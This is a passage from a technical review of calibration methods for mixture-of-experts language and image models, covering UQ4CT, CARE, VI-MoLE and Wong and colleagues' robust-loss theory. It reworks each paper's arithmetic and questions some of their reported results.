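The score must be able to go as low as p, the model's chance of answering correctly. The score is the sum of the two largest of K shares, and because all the shares sum to one, it can't be less than 2/K. With eight adapters the minimum is 0.25, which is also the accuracy of random guessing on four-option questions, so the limit does little harm. With four adapters the minimum would be 0.5, and the score would be too high on every question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right.

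For a single question, the ideal value of p would be 1 or 0, because the model's answer is either right or wrong. Values in between arise because the router can't distinguish some questions from others. If it treats 100 questions alike and the model gets 70 of them right, the best shared value of p is 0.70. This is ordinary calibration, and a router that treated all questions alike would satisfy it too.

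A bigger worry is that the proof averages over the whole data distribution, while training uses only the fine-tuning questions. If the model comes to answer 98% of those correctly but only 88% of new ones, the loss pushes the average score toward 0.98, which is 0.10 too high for the new questions (own arithmetic). Computing this loss on held-out questions would avoid the problem but leave less data for training. The proof also doesn't constrain the score on questions unlike the training data.

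The proof also treats p as fixed, although the router helps determine the answer. In reinforcement learning, rewarding only the Brier score led models to give answers that were sure to be wrong, because certain failure is easy to predict. UQ4CT is less prone to this because the log loss still rewards the right answer, and because c is either 0 or 1 and has no gradient, so the added loss changes the weights only through F.

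### The score and the measured confidence

Niu and colleagues compute ECE from the model's answer probabilities, using 15 bins, but the proof is about the router score. A router score that matched the accuracy perfectly would not by itself make the answer probabilities calibrated.

The paper's formula for the adapted layer suggests one way the loss could affect the answer. Each expert's output includes the frozen matrix's output, and the layer multiplies it by the expert's routing weight without rescaling the top two weights to sum to one. If those weights add up to 0.6, the frozen matrix's contribution shrinks to 60% of its normal size. In the attention layers this applies to both queries and keys, so their dot products shrink to about 36% and attention spreads more evenly (own arithmetic, ignoring the adapters' contribution). Uncertain routing could therefore have these effects throughout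 the model. If the code rescales the weights, as many MoE implementations do, the effects disappear. The loss could then affect the answer only by changing which adapters run, how the two are weighted relative to each other, and what the adapters in earlier layers learn.

Measuring ECE on the router score as well would show whether the training has the effect described in the proof. Without that measurement, UQ4CT is best judged as a training method that may improve answer probabilities for reasons not fully understood.

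### Results on familiar questions

Niu and colleagues first tested UQ4CT mainly on Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, and later repeated the work on Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested Mistral-7B. The table gives ECE on OpenBookQA for models fine-tuned on that dataset. MixLoRA is the same mixture of adapters without the calibration loss.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
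| One LoRA adapter | 0.102 | 0.133 | 0.073 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.172 | 0.064 | 0.120 |
| MixLoRA | 0.129 | 0.105 | 0.066 |
| UQ4CT | 0.050 | 0.079 | 0.033 |

On Llama-2-7B, the mixture alone was worse calibrated than a single adapter, so the improvement must come from the loss. On Mistral-7B, the mixture and the loss each lowered ECE by about the same amount, and on Llama-3.1-8B, most of the improvement came from the loss. Accuracy barely changed; on Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.884 with UQ4CT and 0.883 with MixLoRA.

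UQ4CT's claimed reduction in ECE of more than 25% holds against a single adapter on all four multiple-choice datasets that Niu and colleagues used with Llama-3.1-8B. The reductions there range from 32% to 69% by my calculation. The claim doesn't hold against BLoB, which learns a spread for the adapter weights during fine-tuning and here averages ten forward passes. BLoB had an ECE of 0.038 on OpenBookQA, and its ECE on ARC-Easy was lower than UQ4CT's (0.034 against 0.040). UQ4CT needs only one pass, which may matter more in practice than these differences.

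With 500 questions, the differences are also too small to rank the two methods. A perfectly calibrated model with 88% accuracy would have a measured ECE of about 0.011 if all its answers fell in one bin and 0.044 if they filled 15 bins equally (own arithmetic). Both methods' ECEs are within that range.

Fine-tuning did not always cause the overconfidence that UQ4CT is meant to correct. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on OpenBookQA from 0.114 to 0.073. It also lowered ECE on ARC-Easy and a set of climate questions, and raised it only on ARC-Challenge.

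None of these comparisons includes temperature scaling. Unlike UQ4CT, it would need held-out questions, but a developer with several thousand training questions could set aside a few hundred.

### Results on unfamiliar questions

To test calibration under distribution shift, Niu and colleagues used the same test as Yang and colleagues, training on OpenBookQA and testing on ARC and four subject areas from MMLU. With Llama-2-7B, UQ4CT had an ECE of 0.065 and 0.089 on the two ARC sets. On the MMLU subjects, its ECE ranged from 0.196 to 0.259, which was the lowest of the methods they compared but still large, and its accuracy was only 34 to 40%.

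The newer model did better everywhere:

| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECE, one LoRA adapter | 0.096 | 0.148 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.240 |
| ECE, ensemble of 8 | 0.107 | 0.154 | 0.140 | 0.174 | 0.199 | 0.161 |
| ECE, MixLoRA | 0.099 | 0.145 | 0.171 | 0.178 | 0.216 | 0.180 |
| ECE, Laplace-LoRA | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.137 | 0.155 | 0.190 | 0.157 |
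| ECE, BLoB, 10 passes | 0.030 | 0.058 | 0.115 | 0.149 | 0.197 | 0.145 |
| ECE, UQ4CT | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.132 | 0.181 | 0.132 |
| Accuracy, UQ4CT | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.533 | 0.611 | 0.454 | 0.611 |

UQ4CT's ECE stayed close to its OpenBookQA value of 0.033 under the near shift, but rose to three to five times that value under the far shift. On the MMLU subjects, its ECE is at most 0.017 lower than BLoB's, while its own results varied by 0.019 to 0.044 between runs, so their order could easily change.

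Engineering is a weak test because it has only about 145 questions, all from MMLU's electrical engineering set. With so few, even a calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.12 if its answers filled the 15 bins evenly (own arithmetic). UQ4CT was also 6.4 percentage points more accurate than MixLoRA in this subject, and its ECE was only 0.046 lower, so higher accuracy at the same confidence could explain the whole improvement. In the other three subjects, the two methods were almost equally accurate, so the lower ECE there comes from the confidence.

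Other adapter methods are also better calibrated under a near shift than under a far one. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports results for C-LoRA, an uncertainty method without a mixture, with the same base model and training data. C-LoRA's ECE was 0.065 on OpenBookQA, 0.056 and 0.071 on the ARC sets, and 0.265 and 0.303 on chemistry and physics, where accuracy was 46% and 40%. The far subjects differ from those in the table, so these results don't show which method is better.

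### Changing the weight of the loss

Niu and colleagues varied the weight of the calibration loss. On Llama-3.1-8B, ECE on OpenBookQA was 0.127 at a weight of 0 and 0.033 at a weight of 1, where accuracy was also highest. Even small weights helped considerably, while weights above 1 worsened both accuracy and calibration.

Setting the weight of the calibration loss to 0 turns UQ4CT into plain MixLoRA. The ECE reported at that weight is 0.127, but the main results give MixLoRA an ECE of 0.066, about half as much. The calibration loss therefore lowers ECE by either 0.094 or 0.033, depending on which baseline is right (own arithmetic). The 0.127 is close to the 0.129 reported for MixLoRA on the older Llama-2-7B.

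The tests of how many adapters to run raise the same doubt about the newer ablations. These are the ECEs on OpenBookQA, with four decimals because the pattern is otherwise hard to see:

| Adapters run per token | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0769 | 0.0754 |
| 2 | 0.0500 | 0.0334 |
| 3 | 0.0580 | 0.0568 |
| 4 | 0.0767 | 0.0752 |
| 5 | 0.0629 | 0.0616 |

Except in the row for two adapters, every Llama-3.1 figure equals the corresponding Llama-2 figure multiplied by 0.98 and rounded (my calculation). Two separately trained models whose accuracies differ by more than 11 percentage points are very unlikely to produce this pattern. I would therefore not use the Llama-3.1 ablations as further confirmation of any result, which leaves only the Llama-2 experiment to support the choice of two adapters.

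In another experiment, the weight rose gradually from 0 to 1 over the first 50 training steps. This increased ECE from 0.033 to 0.069 on OpenBookQA and from 0.044 to 0.100 on ARC-Challenge. Niu and colleagues explain that the loss is most useful at the start, when the adapters have learned little and low scores lead the router to try more of them. If so, the result is hard to reconcile with the proof. The optimum is the same with or without the slow start, so a training run that reached it would not depend so heavily on its first 50 steps.

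### Opposite results for Laplace-LoRA

Laplace-LoRA raised ECE on OpenBookQA from 0.102 to 0.172 in Niu and colleagues' Llama-2 experiment. Yang and colleagues, who invented the method, had found a drop from 0.161 to 0.064 with the same base model.

*Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) also reports that Laplace-LoRA lowers ECE, but this is not independent evidence for Yang and colleagues' result. Its figures for Qwen on OpenBookQA, 0.161 and 0.064, are the same as theirs. Dialameh and colleagues write that they compare their method with baselines "reported in" Yang and colleagues' paper, which could mean that they reused only the choice of baselines or that they copied the results. The conflict is therefore between two studies of Llama-2-7B.

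Yang and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on the queries, the values and the output layer, about 6 million weights in all, with a batch size of 4. Niu and colleagues used a batch size of 16 and gave their single-adapter baselines rank 80, to bring them closer to the size of the mixture. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-80 baseline has 210 million weights, 35 times as many as Yang and colleagues trained (own arithmetic). Niu and colleagues took their settings for the Laplace approximation from a public code repository.

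These differences could make the correction too strong. Every extra adapter weight that the data doesn't determine adds variance to the answer, and the starting model was less overconfident. In the earlier two-option example, a variance of 4 in the logit difference lowered the confidence from 0.88 to 0.78, which is close to the model's accuracy if it is right 80% of the time. A variance of 16 would lower the confidence to 0.68, which is 0.12 below that accuracy, while the original confidence was 0.08 above it (own arithmetic). Refitting the prior variance for the larger adapters might have prevented an overcorrection.

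A failed run is another possible explanation, at least on the newer model. Laplace-LoRA's accuracy on OpenBookQA with Llama-3.1-8B was 86.0% ± 6.0 points, while most other methods varied by about one point. By our own arithmetic, three runs would give these figures if two were near 89.5% and one near 79%. On ARC, after the same training on OpenBookQA, Laplace-LoRA's accuracy varied by less than one point, and it clearly improved on the single adapter. The published numbers are not enough to determine which explanation is right. On Mistral-7B, Laplace-LoRA had a lower ECE on OpenBookQA than UQ4CT.

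The conflict affects whether UQ4CT outperforms Laplace-LoRA under shift. On Llama-2-7B, Yang and colleagues' own Laplace-LoRA results under shift were within 0.003 of UQ4CT's on the two ARC sets, and their range on the MMLU subjects, 0.158 to 0.255, was slightly lower. So on this older model, UQ4CT has a clear lead over Niu and colleagues' rerun of Laplace-LoRA but not over the original results, although this comparison is rough too because the training set-ups differ.

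### Training needs answers that can be checked

Calculating the calibration loss during training requires checking whether each answer is right. This is trivial for multiple-choice questions. For free text, Niu and colleagues replaced the exact match with F1, a word-overlap score that combines the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the answer. They counted an answer as right if its F1 was above 0.3.

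This grader is crude because it measures word overlap. If the reference is the single word "Canberra", a correct answer of six distinct words has an F1 of 0.29 and counts as wrong. If the reference is "The capital is Canberra", the answer "The capital is Sydney" has an F1 of 0.75 and counts as right (own arithmetic). A model trained on such labels learns to predict overlap, which only partly matches correctness.

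With this measure, UQ4CT on an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.061 on TruthfulQA and 0.066 on TriviaQA. The best of five other methods, applied to the same mixture without the calibration loss, had 0.099 and 0.086. Accuracy on TriviaQA was about the same for all methods, but on TruthfulQA it was 94.6% for UQ4CT and 84 to 87% for the others. It is not obvious why a loss that only adjusts the router score would raise accuracy that much, and the lenient grading makes it hard to tell what improved.

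Niu and colleagues describe these tests as exploratory and leave long reasoning and multi-step answers to future work. They suggest replacing the exact check with a reward model, which scores answers. The reward model's mistakes would then affect the router score. Long answers would also need a rule for combining the routing weights of many tokens.

Training UQ4CT takes relatively little time and memory. A run took 25 to 50 minutes on an A100 graphics processor, and Niu and colleagues estimate that it needs 7.5% more peak memory than a single adapter.

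### Later methods that mix adapters

Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure*, also read uncertainty from the router of a mixture of LoRA adapters, but without a special loss. Their method, CARE, works on a mixture that is already trained. It runs adapters in order of routing weight until the weights sum to a threshold, then runs at most two more if the chosen adapters' outputs disagree. A token with concentrated routing might use one adapter, while a token with flat routing might use eight. The threshold keeps the average at four.

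CARE did not improve calibration. Its ECE was 0.186, compared with 0.175 for the same mixture with the number of adapters fixed at four. It did detect shifted inputs better, with an AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.651 for router entropy and 0.640 for the answer probability. CARE also assumes that answers are more likely to be right when routing is concentrated. UQ4CT's loss is designed to produce this relationship, but Yoon and colleagues' findings on misrouted tokens cast doubt on it for ordinary routers.

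Even these small gains need independent confirmation. In the accuracy tables, the baseline DoRA beats plain LoRA by exactly 0.6 percentage points in all 24 comparisons, across two base models and tests as different as mathematics and common sense (own comparison). Several other pairs of baselines also differ by a constant, whereas real experiments would show some variation from test to test.

The same researchers then questioned CARE's premise in *Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Saliencro, Desai and colleagues, 2026). They point out that a model can be equally uncertain about two questions for different reasons. For one question, an adapter that hasn't run may hold the missing information, while for the other, the adapters may all indicate that the question is ambiguous, so running more of them would waste computation. A single score such as UQ4CT's can't distinguish these cases.

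VI-MoLE trains a small network to predict how far the current answer is from the one that all the adapters together would give. It runs another adapter only where this is expected to help, and declines to answer if a separate estimate of the remaining risk is too high. To allow for errors in the predictions, it measures the worst underestimate on each held-out example and adds a margin to the predictions that is large enough to cover most of these errors. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the margin is the 90th smallest error (own arithmetic).

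The guarantee applies to new examples drawn from the same source as the held-out ones, and Saliencro and colleagues warn that it can fail under distribution shift. It bounds the distance from the joint answer of all the adapters, so that distance is zero once they have all run, even if the joint answer is wrong. The abstract describes a protocol for testing the method but gives no measured results.

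## Why calibrated experts can form a miscalibrated mixture

None of the mixture-of-experts methods described so far has a guarantee that holds under distribution shift. Wong and colleagues look for one in their ICML 2026 paper. They start from the most favourable case, in which every expert is calibrated, and ask whether the mixture is calibrated too. Each expert in their analysis is a complete predictor that outputs a probability for a yes/no outcome. The answer depends on whether the router picks one expert or averages several.

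### Hard routing passes calibration on

Under hard routing, the mixture's output is simply the output of the chosen expert. Write h(X) for the chosen expert. Each expert is calibrated on the inputs it receives if

P(Y = 1 | h(X) = k, f_k(X) = p) = p, for every expert k and probability p.

If the data change but the share of yes outcomes stays the same for every pair of expert and probability, the mixture stays calibrated for the same reason as a model that is calibrated on each kind of question. The inputs on which the mixture outputs p fall into groups, one for each expert. Every group still has a share p of yes outcomes, so all the groups combined do too, whatever their relative sizes.

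The simplest such shift is a change in how often the router picks each expert. If a history expert handles 80% of questions in training and 20% in use, the mixture stays calibrated as long as the history questions are of the same kind as before. Each expert must be calibrated separately, though, because errors that cancel between experts stop cancelling when the split changes.

The condition is hard to meet. If the history expert receives harder history questions, its accuracy at a given confidence falls and the guarantee no longer holds. With a single expert, the condition requires accuracy at each confidence to stay the same, which is the same as requiring calibration on the new data. Hard routing therefore protects against a shift only to the extent that the router separates the kinds of input whose frequencies change.

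### Two calibrated experts under soft routing

Under soft routing, several experts have weight on the same question, so Wong and colleagues use a weighted definition. Expert k is calibrated on its own view of the data if

E[r_k(X) · (Y − f_k(X)) | f_k(X) = p] = 0, for every p,

where r_k(X) is the router's weight on that expert. A question with a weight of 0.7 counts for more in the expert's view than one with a weight of 0.3.

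In an example invented for this report, a model answers two equally common kinds of question, A and B, and gets 70% of A and 50% of B right. Each expert outputs one fixed probability that the model's answer is right.

| | Kind A | Kind B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share right | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Router's weights, expert 1 / expert 2 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.7 |
| Expert 1's output | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Expert 2's output | 0.56 | 0.56 |
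| Mixture's output | 0.616 | 0.584 |

The share of right answers in expert 1's view is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.64, so the expert's output of 0.64 is calibrated. The same calculation for expert 2 gives 0.56. On kind A, the mixture outputs 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.616, which is 0.084 too low. On kind B, its output is 0.084 too high. The mixture's ECE is therefore 0.084, even though the data has not changed.

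Each expert's confidence already averages over the two kinds of question, and the router then averages the experts, which pulls the outputs even closer together. Only the overall average is correct, since the mean output and the accuracy are both 0.60. Wong and colleagues show that this holds in general, because summing the condition over all the experts gives E[Y − f(X)] = 0, which constrains the mixture's average but not its individual confidence levels.

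### Disagreement is enough to break calibration

Forecasting researchers have long known a version of this result. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts of a yes/no event is never calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended this beyond yes/no events and showed that the averaged forecast is too spread out, or underconfident.

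These theorems assume fixed weights, while a router changes its weights from one input to the next. The proof for fixed weights in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) compares average squares, and a similar comparison works with a router (own derivation):

1. Multiply each expert's calibration condition by its output and add up over the experts. This gives E[f · Y] = E[Σ_k r_k f_k²].
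2. If the mixture is calibrated as well, then E[f · Y] = E[f²].
3. Subtracting one from the other leaves E[Σ_k r_k (f_k − f)²] = 0.

The last expression is the experts' average squared distance from the mixture, weighted by the router. It is zero only if all experts with nonzero weight on an input give the same output. A soft mixture of calibrated experts is therefore miscalibrated unless the experts always agree. The same algebra shows that the average calibration error is at least twice this squared distance. If the experts are typically 0.1 away from the mixture, the error is at least 0.02. Hard routing avoids this problem because it gives all the weight on each input to one expert.

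Conversely, a soft mixture can be calibrated when its experts aren't. In the example, outputs of 0.85 from expert 1 and 0.35 from expert 2 would give mixture outputs of 0.70 on kind A and 0.50 on kind B (own arithmetic). Neither expert would be calibrated on its own view, where the share of right answers is 0.64 for expert 1 and 0.56 for expert 2.

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the log loss applies to the mixture's prediction, so training rewards a calibrated mixture whether or not the individual experts are calibrated. They write that proper losses encourage calibrated experts, but a loss on the mixture can discourage them. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) studies the related question of when an accurate mixture also determines its individual experts. Using fewer experts per input makes them easier to tell apart there, but it also changes how much can be learned from the data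 about each expert elsewhere.

### Errors that cancel until the mix changes

Wong and colleagues' main theorem for soft routing, Proposition 4.1, concerns what happens when the data shift. Call the complete set of router weights and expert outputs for one input its *configuration*, S. The configuration determines the mixture's output f, but many configurations can give the same output. Let m(S) be the share of yes outcomes in training among inputs with configuration S. The shift makes each configuration more or less common by a factor a(S) and leaves m(S) unchanged. Among inputs with output p, the average error after the shift is then

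E_test[Y − f | f = p] = E_train[a(S) · (m(S) − p) | f = p] / E_train[a(S) | f = p].

Calibration survives every such shift if and only if m(S) = f for essentially every configuration.

Suppose the mixture outputs 0.6 in two equally common configurations, but the outcome is yes 70% of the time in one and 50% in the other. The errors of +0.1 and −0.1 cancel, so the mixture is calibrated at 0.6. If the share of the 70% configuration falls from 50% to 20%, the factors a(S) are 0.4 and 1.6, and the formula gives an error of −0.06. The output is still 0.6, but only 54% of outcomes are yes (own arithmetic).

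The "only if" part has a short proof. If m(S) is above f for some configurations, a shift could leave only those configurations. Every error would then be positive, so the errors could not cancel.

This reasoning isn't specific to mixtures, because the proof requires only that S determines the output. If the input itself replaces the configuration, the same reasoning shows that any classifier stays calibrated under every change in the mix of inputs only if its output is the true probability for each input. The model with 0.8 confidence on all history and medicine questions loses calibration in this way even though it has no router.

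The proposition also distinguishes the two versions of the earlier example. With experts at 0.85 and 0.35, the mixture's output is right for each kind of question, so the mixture stays calibrated however common each kind becomes. With the individually calibrated experts at 0.64 and 0.56, the output is off by 0.084 on both kinds, whatever their proportions. Under soft routing, calibrated experts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a calibrated mixture.

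### Whether the experts stay calibrated

Wong and colleagues say that in this failure the mixture becomes miscalibrated while every expert remains calibrated on its own view, but Proposition 4.1 doesn't establish that the experts remain calibrated. It holds the outcomes fixed within each configuration, but an expert's view combines many configurations, and when their proportions change, the expert's calibration can change too.

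In the example, let kind A fall from 50% to 20% of questions. Expert 1 still outputs 0.64, but the share of right answers in its view is now

(0.2 × 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.50) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.57.

Expert 2 outputs 0.56 and its share is 0.52, so both experts have become overconfident (own arithmetic).

It is thus an extra and restrictive assumption that the experts remain calibrated after a shift. If they do, adding up their calibration conditions on the new data again gives E[Y − f(X)] = 0. If a shift makes the mixture's mean output differ from the share of yes outcomes, at least one expert must have lost its calibration. In the example, the mean output after the shift is 0.59 and the accuracy is 0.54.

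By the result on disagreement, if the experts and the mixture are all exactly calibrated before the shift, the experts agree wherever they have weight. When the mixture outputs p, so does every expert that contributed to it, and the mixture's error at p is the sum of the experts' weighted errors at p. If the shift only changes how common existing configurations are and every expert stays calibrated, these errors are all zero, so the mixture stays calibrated too (own derivation). If a mixture of calibrated experts is miscalibrated after such a shift, either it was miscalibrated before the shift or at least one expert has also lost its calibration.

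### Training on reweighted losses

A developer can't see in advance which configurations will become more common. Wong and colleagues therefore use a high loss as a sign that the mixture's output is wrong for a configuration, and train the model to do well when such examples carry more weight. For a batch with losses L₁ to L_n, each example gets the weight

q_i = exp(ηL_i) / Σ_j exp(ηL_j),

and the training loss is Σ_i q_i L_i. Among all the weightings that raise the average loss to a given level, this one stays closest to equal weights, as measured by KL divergence. The number η sets how strongly the weights favour high losses. It is 2 in all the main experiments.

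With log loss and η = 2, an example's weight is proportional to 1/p², where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. If the model gives the right answers in a batch of four examples probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the last example's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and the batch loss rises from 0.38 to 0.93 (my calculation). The first 40% of training uses ordinary log loss, because early losses mostly reflect the model's random initial parameters.

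This version, Robust MoE, also puts weight on examples that are hard for reasons unrelated to routing, such as wrong labels. A variant called Robust Filtered therefore adds the ordinary average loss over the whole batch and reweights only examples that meet at least one of two conditions:

- The mixture's loss exceeds the best single expert's loss by more than 0.000001.
- The experts' weighted squared distance from the mixture exceeds 0.01.

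The threshold for excess loss is so low that the filter may remove very few examples. If two equally weighted experts assign the right answer probabilities of 0.90001 and 0.90000, the mixture's excess loss is about 0.000006, which is enough to keep the example. The filter probably drops only examples on which the experts are almost certain or their predictions are practically identical, so much of the difference between the two methods may come from the added ordinary loss (own inference).

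Wong and colleagues prove that the robust loss limits the average loss on shifted data, up to an allowance that grows with the size of the shift. From this they derive a limit on how closely the mixture's errors can align with the router's weights. The limit is loose because it is the square root of a loss. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, it is at least 0.82 on a scale with a maximum of 1 if every outcome is a 60/40 event (own arithmetic).

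### Results on ambiguous images and online comments

The experiments use ordinary classification networks. A shared image or text network feeds four experts, each a single linear layer that outputs class probabilities, and a small router averages these with softmax weights. Two of the three datasets have a subset that Wong and colleagues treat as hard:

- CIFAR-10H adds labels from about 50 people to each CIFAR-10 test image. The hard subset consists of the 327 images, out of 10,000, on which no label got 70% of the votes.
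- CivilComments contains online comments to classify as toxic or not. The hard subset is the 41% of test comments that mention a demographic group, such as a religion.

The table compares the proposed methods with MoCaE, which fits a separate temperature to each expert before mixing, and with the plain mixture, which has one temperature fitted to its final output.

| Method | CIFAR-10H: accuracy | ECE, all | ECE, hard | CivilComments: accuracy | ECE, all | ECE, hard |
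| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single classifier, no router | 0.922 | 0.054 | 0.276 | 0.913 | 0.069 | 0.105 |
| Plain mixture | 0.920 | 0.055 | 0.281 | 0.912 | 0.071 | 0.108 |
| Plain mixture, one temperature | 0.920 | 0.049 | 0.262 | 0.912 | 0.065 | 0.100 |
| MoCaE | 0.920 | 0.049 | 0.262 | 0.912 | 0.066 | 0.101 |
| Robust MoE | 0.904 | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.914 | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| Robust Filtered | 0.910 | 0.013 | 0.122 | 0.915 | 0.027 | 0.040 |

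Robust MoE reduces the hard-subset ECE by about three-quarters on CIFAR-10H and two-thirds on CivilComments. The CIFAR-10H hard subset has only 327 images. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated model with the same accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.08 if its answers were spread evenly across the 15 bins (own arithmetic), so 0.074 is as low as this test can meaningfully measure.

On CIFAR-10H, the improvement comes with a higher overall ECE and lower accuracy. The plain mixture has a mean confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.92, so it is overconfident by 0.06. Robust MoE has a mean confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.90, so it is underconfident by about 0.11, and this raises the overall ECE from 0.055 to 0.090. Its mean confidence is close to its accuracy on the hard images (0.63 and 0.61), but it is underconfident by 0.11 on the easy ones. Accuracy falls by 1.6 percentage points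 overall and 2.5 on the hard subset. Robust Filtered avoids the underconfidence but has a higher ECE on the hard images.

The method's results are stronger on CivilComments. ECE falls on both the full test set and the hard subset, accuracy rises slightly, and Wong and colleagues find lower ECE for all eight demographic groups they examine.

The third dataset, PACS, has pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles. The model is trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Each cell gives accuracy and ECE.

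| Method | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single classifier | 0.943 / 0.031 | 0.780 / 0.128 | 0.730 / 0.166 | 0.637 / 0.217 |
| Plain mixture | 0.941 / 0.033 | 0.767 / 0.141 | 0.732 / 0.171 | 0.667 / 0.183 |
| MoCaE | 0.941 / 0.027 | 0.767 / 0.119 | 0.732 / 0.147 | 0.667 / 0.190 |
| Robust MoE | 0.931 / 0.018 | 0.692 / 0.088 | 0.723 / 0.108 | 0.666 / 0.033 |
| Robust Filtered | 0.930 / 0.016 | 0.732 / 0.075 | 0.718 / 0.135 | 0.670 / 0.065 |

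ECE falls in every style, and most on sketches, where accuracy stays the same. On art, Robust MoE loses 7.5 percentage points of accuracy. Robust Filtered, the version that selects training examples where experts disagree, is less accurate than the plain mixture on four of the six test sets, although Wong and colleagues write in their lay summary that training on such examples improves both accuracy and calibration.

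### Experts that may hardly disagree

Wong and colleagues treat MoCaE as the main test of their theory. MoCaE calibrates each expert but still has a hard-subset ECE of 0.262, so they conclude that calibrating experts individually is not enough. Their theory implies this, but the experiment is weak evidence for it.

Oksuz and colleagues designed MoCaE to combine complete object detectors. According to *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (2026), the aim was to stop the most confident detectors from dominating the result. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a gain of up to 2.5 points of average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy. Separately built detectors can have very different confidence scales. Wong and colleagues' experts are four linear layers that take the same features as input and are trained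 together, so their confidence scales may need little equalising.

The results support this. In all eight combinations of dataset and subset, MoCaE's ECE is within 0.001 of the ECE from applying a single temperature to the whole mixture (own comparison), and its accuracy matches the plain mixture's to three decimals. Wong and colleagues attribute the matching accuracy to MoCaE only rescaling probabilities, but rescaling experts separately can change the mixture's answer. Suppose two equally weighted experts give option A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, so the mixture gives A 0.55 and picks it. Applying a temperature of 2 to the first expert alone lowers its 0.9 to 0.75, and the mixture then gives A 0.475 and picks the other option (own arithmetic). The simplest explanation for the matching figures is that the four experts give almost the same output on almost every input. If so, these models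 have very few of the conflicting configurations that, in the theory, cause miscalibration.

MoCaE doesn't seem to have calibrated the experts either. On all CIFAR-10H images, its mixture has a mean confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.92. The mixture's highest probability is never above the weighted average of the experts' highest probabilities, so the experts' mean confidence is at least 0.97. If they were calibrated, they would be right at least 97% of the time on average, while their mixture is right only 92% of the time. On the hard images, the corresponding figures are 89% and 64% (own arithmetic). The experts are far more likely to be overconfident than calibrated on both sets. Wong and colleagues give no calibration figures for individual experts.

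An incomplete temperature fit may partly explain the mixture's miscalibration. Scaling with a single temperature lowered the plain mixture's ECE on CIFAR-10H only from 0.055 to 0.049, whereas in Guo and colleagues' experiments it removed most of the error on similar image sets. Wong and colleagues fitted the mixture's temperature by running an optimiser for 50 steps with a step size of 0.01. If each step covers 1% of the remaining distance to the best temperature, the fit stops after about 40% of the way, by my arithmetic.

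The plain mixture and MoCaE are overconfident on the hard images by about 0.27 and 0.25, whereas averaging tends to produce underconfidence. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) proves that if an ensemble and all its members have mean confidence equal to accuracy, the ensemble can't be more accurate than its members are on average. So when averaging calibrated members improves accuracy, the ensemble must be underconfident. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* also finds that averaged forecasts tend towards underconfidence as the forecasters differ more.

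For ensembles, it does matter whether temperatures are fitted before or after averaging. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that fitting them before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted images, while fitting one afterwards was better on familiar images. This fits the theory of averaging, in which calibrated members form an underconfident ensemble. That underconfidence is a drawback on familiar data but partly offsets the drop in accuracy after a shift (own inference). The order made no difference in Wong and colleagues' mixtures, which is another sign that their experts barely differ.

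### A single classifier fails the same way

Routing adds almost nothing to these models' overconfidence on hard inputs. The single classifier, which has no router and no experts to average, has an ECE of 0.276 on the hard CIFAR-10H images, compared with 0.281 for the plain mixture. The difference is much smaller than the standard errors of 0.018 and 0.019. On CivilComments, the ECEs are 0.105 for the single classifier and 0.108 for the mixture.

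Training the single classifier with the robust loss would test whether the remedy works by fixing routing. This control would be easy to run because the loss doesn't need a router. Wong and colleagues report neither this control nor a hard-routed model, which their theory suggests should hold up better. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes the same general approach for ordinary networks, with an adversary that puts more weight on high-loss examples.

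There is a theoretical reason to expect the single classifier to improve as well. Wong and colleagues build their loss from log loss, which is proper, but the reweighted loss is not. They show that it has two parts:

robust loss = (1/η) · ln(mean of exp(ηL)) + (1/η) · KL(q ‖ equal weights).

The logarithm is the tilted average that *BUDDY* also uses, and the KL term grows as the weights concentrate on a few examples. With η = 2, minimising the tilted average means minimising the mean of 1/p². *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification* (2019) analyses a family of losses indexed by a number α, and this loss is the case α = 1/3. For each α, the output that minimises the expected loss is the true probabilities raised to the power α and rescaled to sum to one. This output equals the true probabilities only at α = 1, where the loss is log loss.

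For a yes/no event with a true probability of 0.9, the best output under the tilted average is 0.68, which is also what dividing the logits by 3 gives. The KL term lowers it further, to about 0.62 if every input has the same true probability of 0.9 (own arithmetic). The robust loss therefore pushes any classifier towards less extreme probabilities, with or without a router. This would reduce overconfidence on hard images and cause underconfidence on easy ones, as happened on CIFAR-10H.

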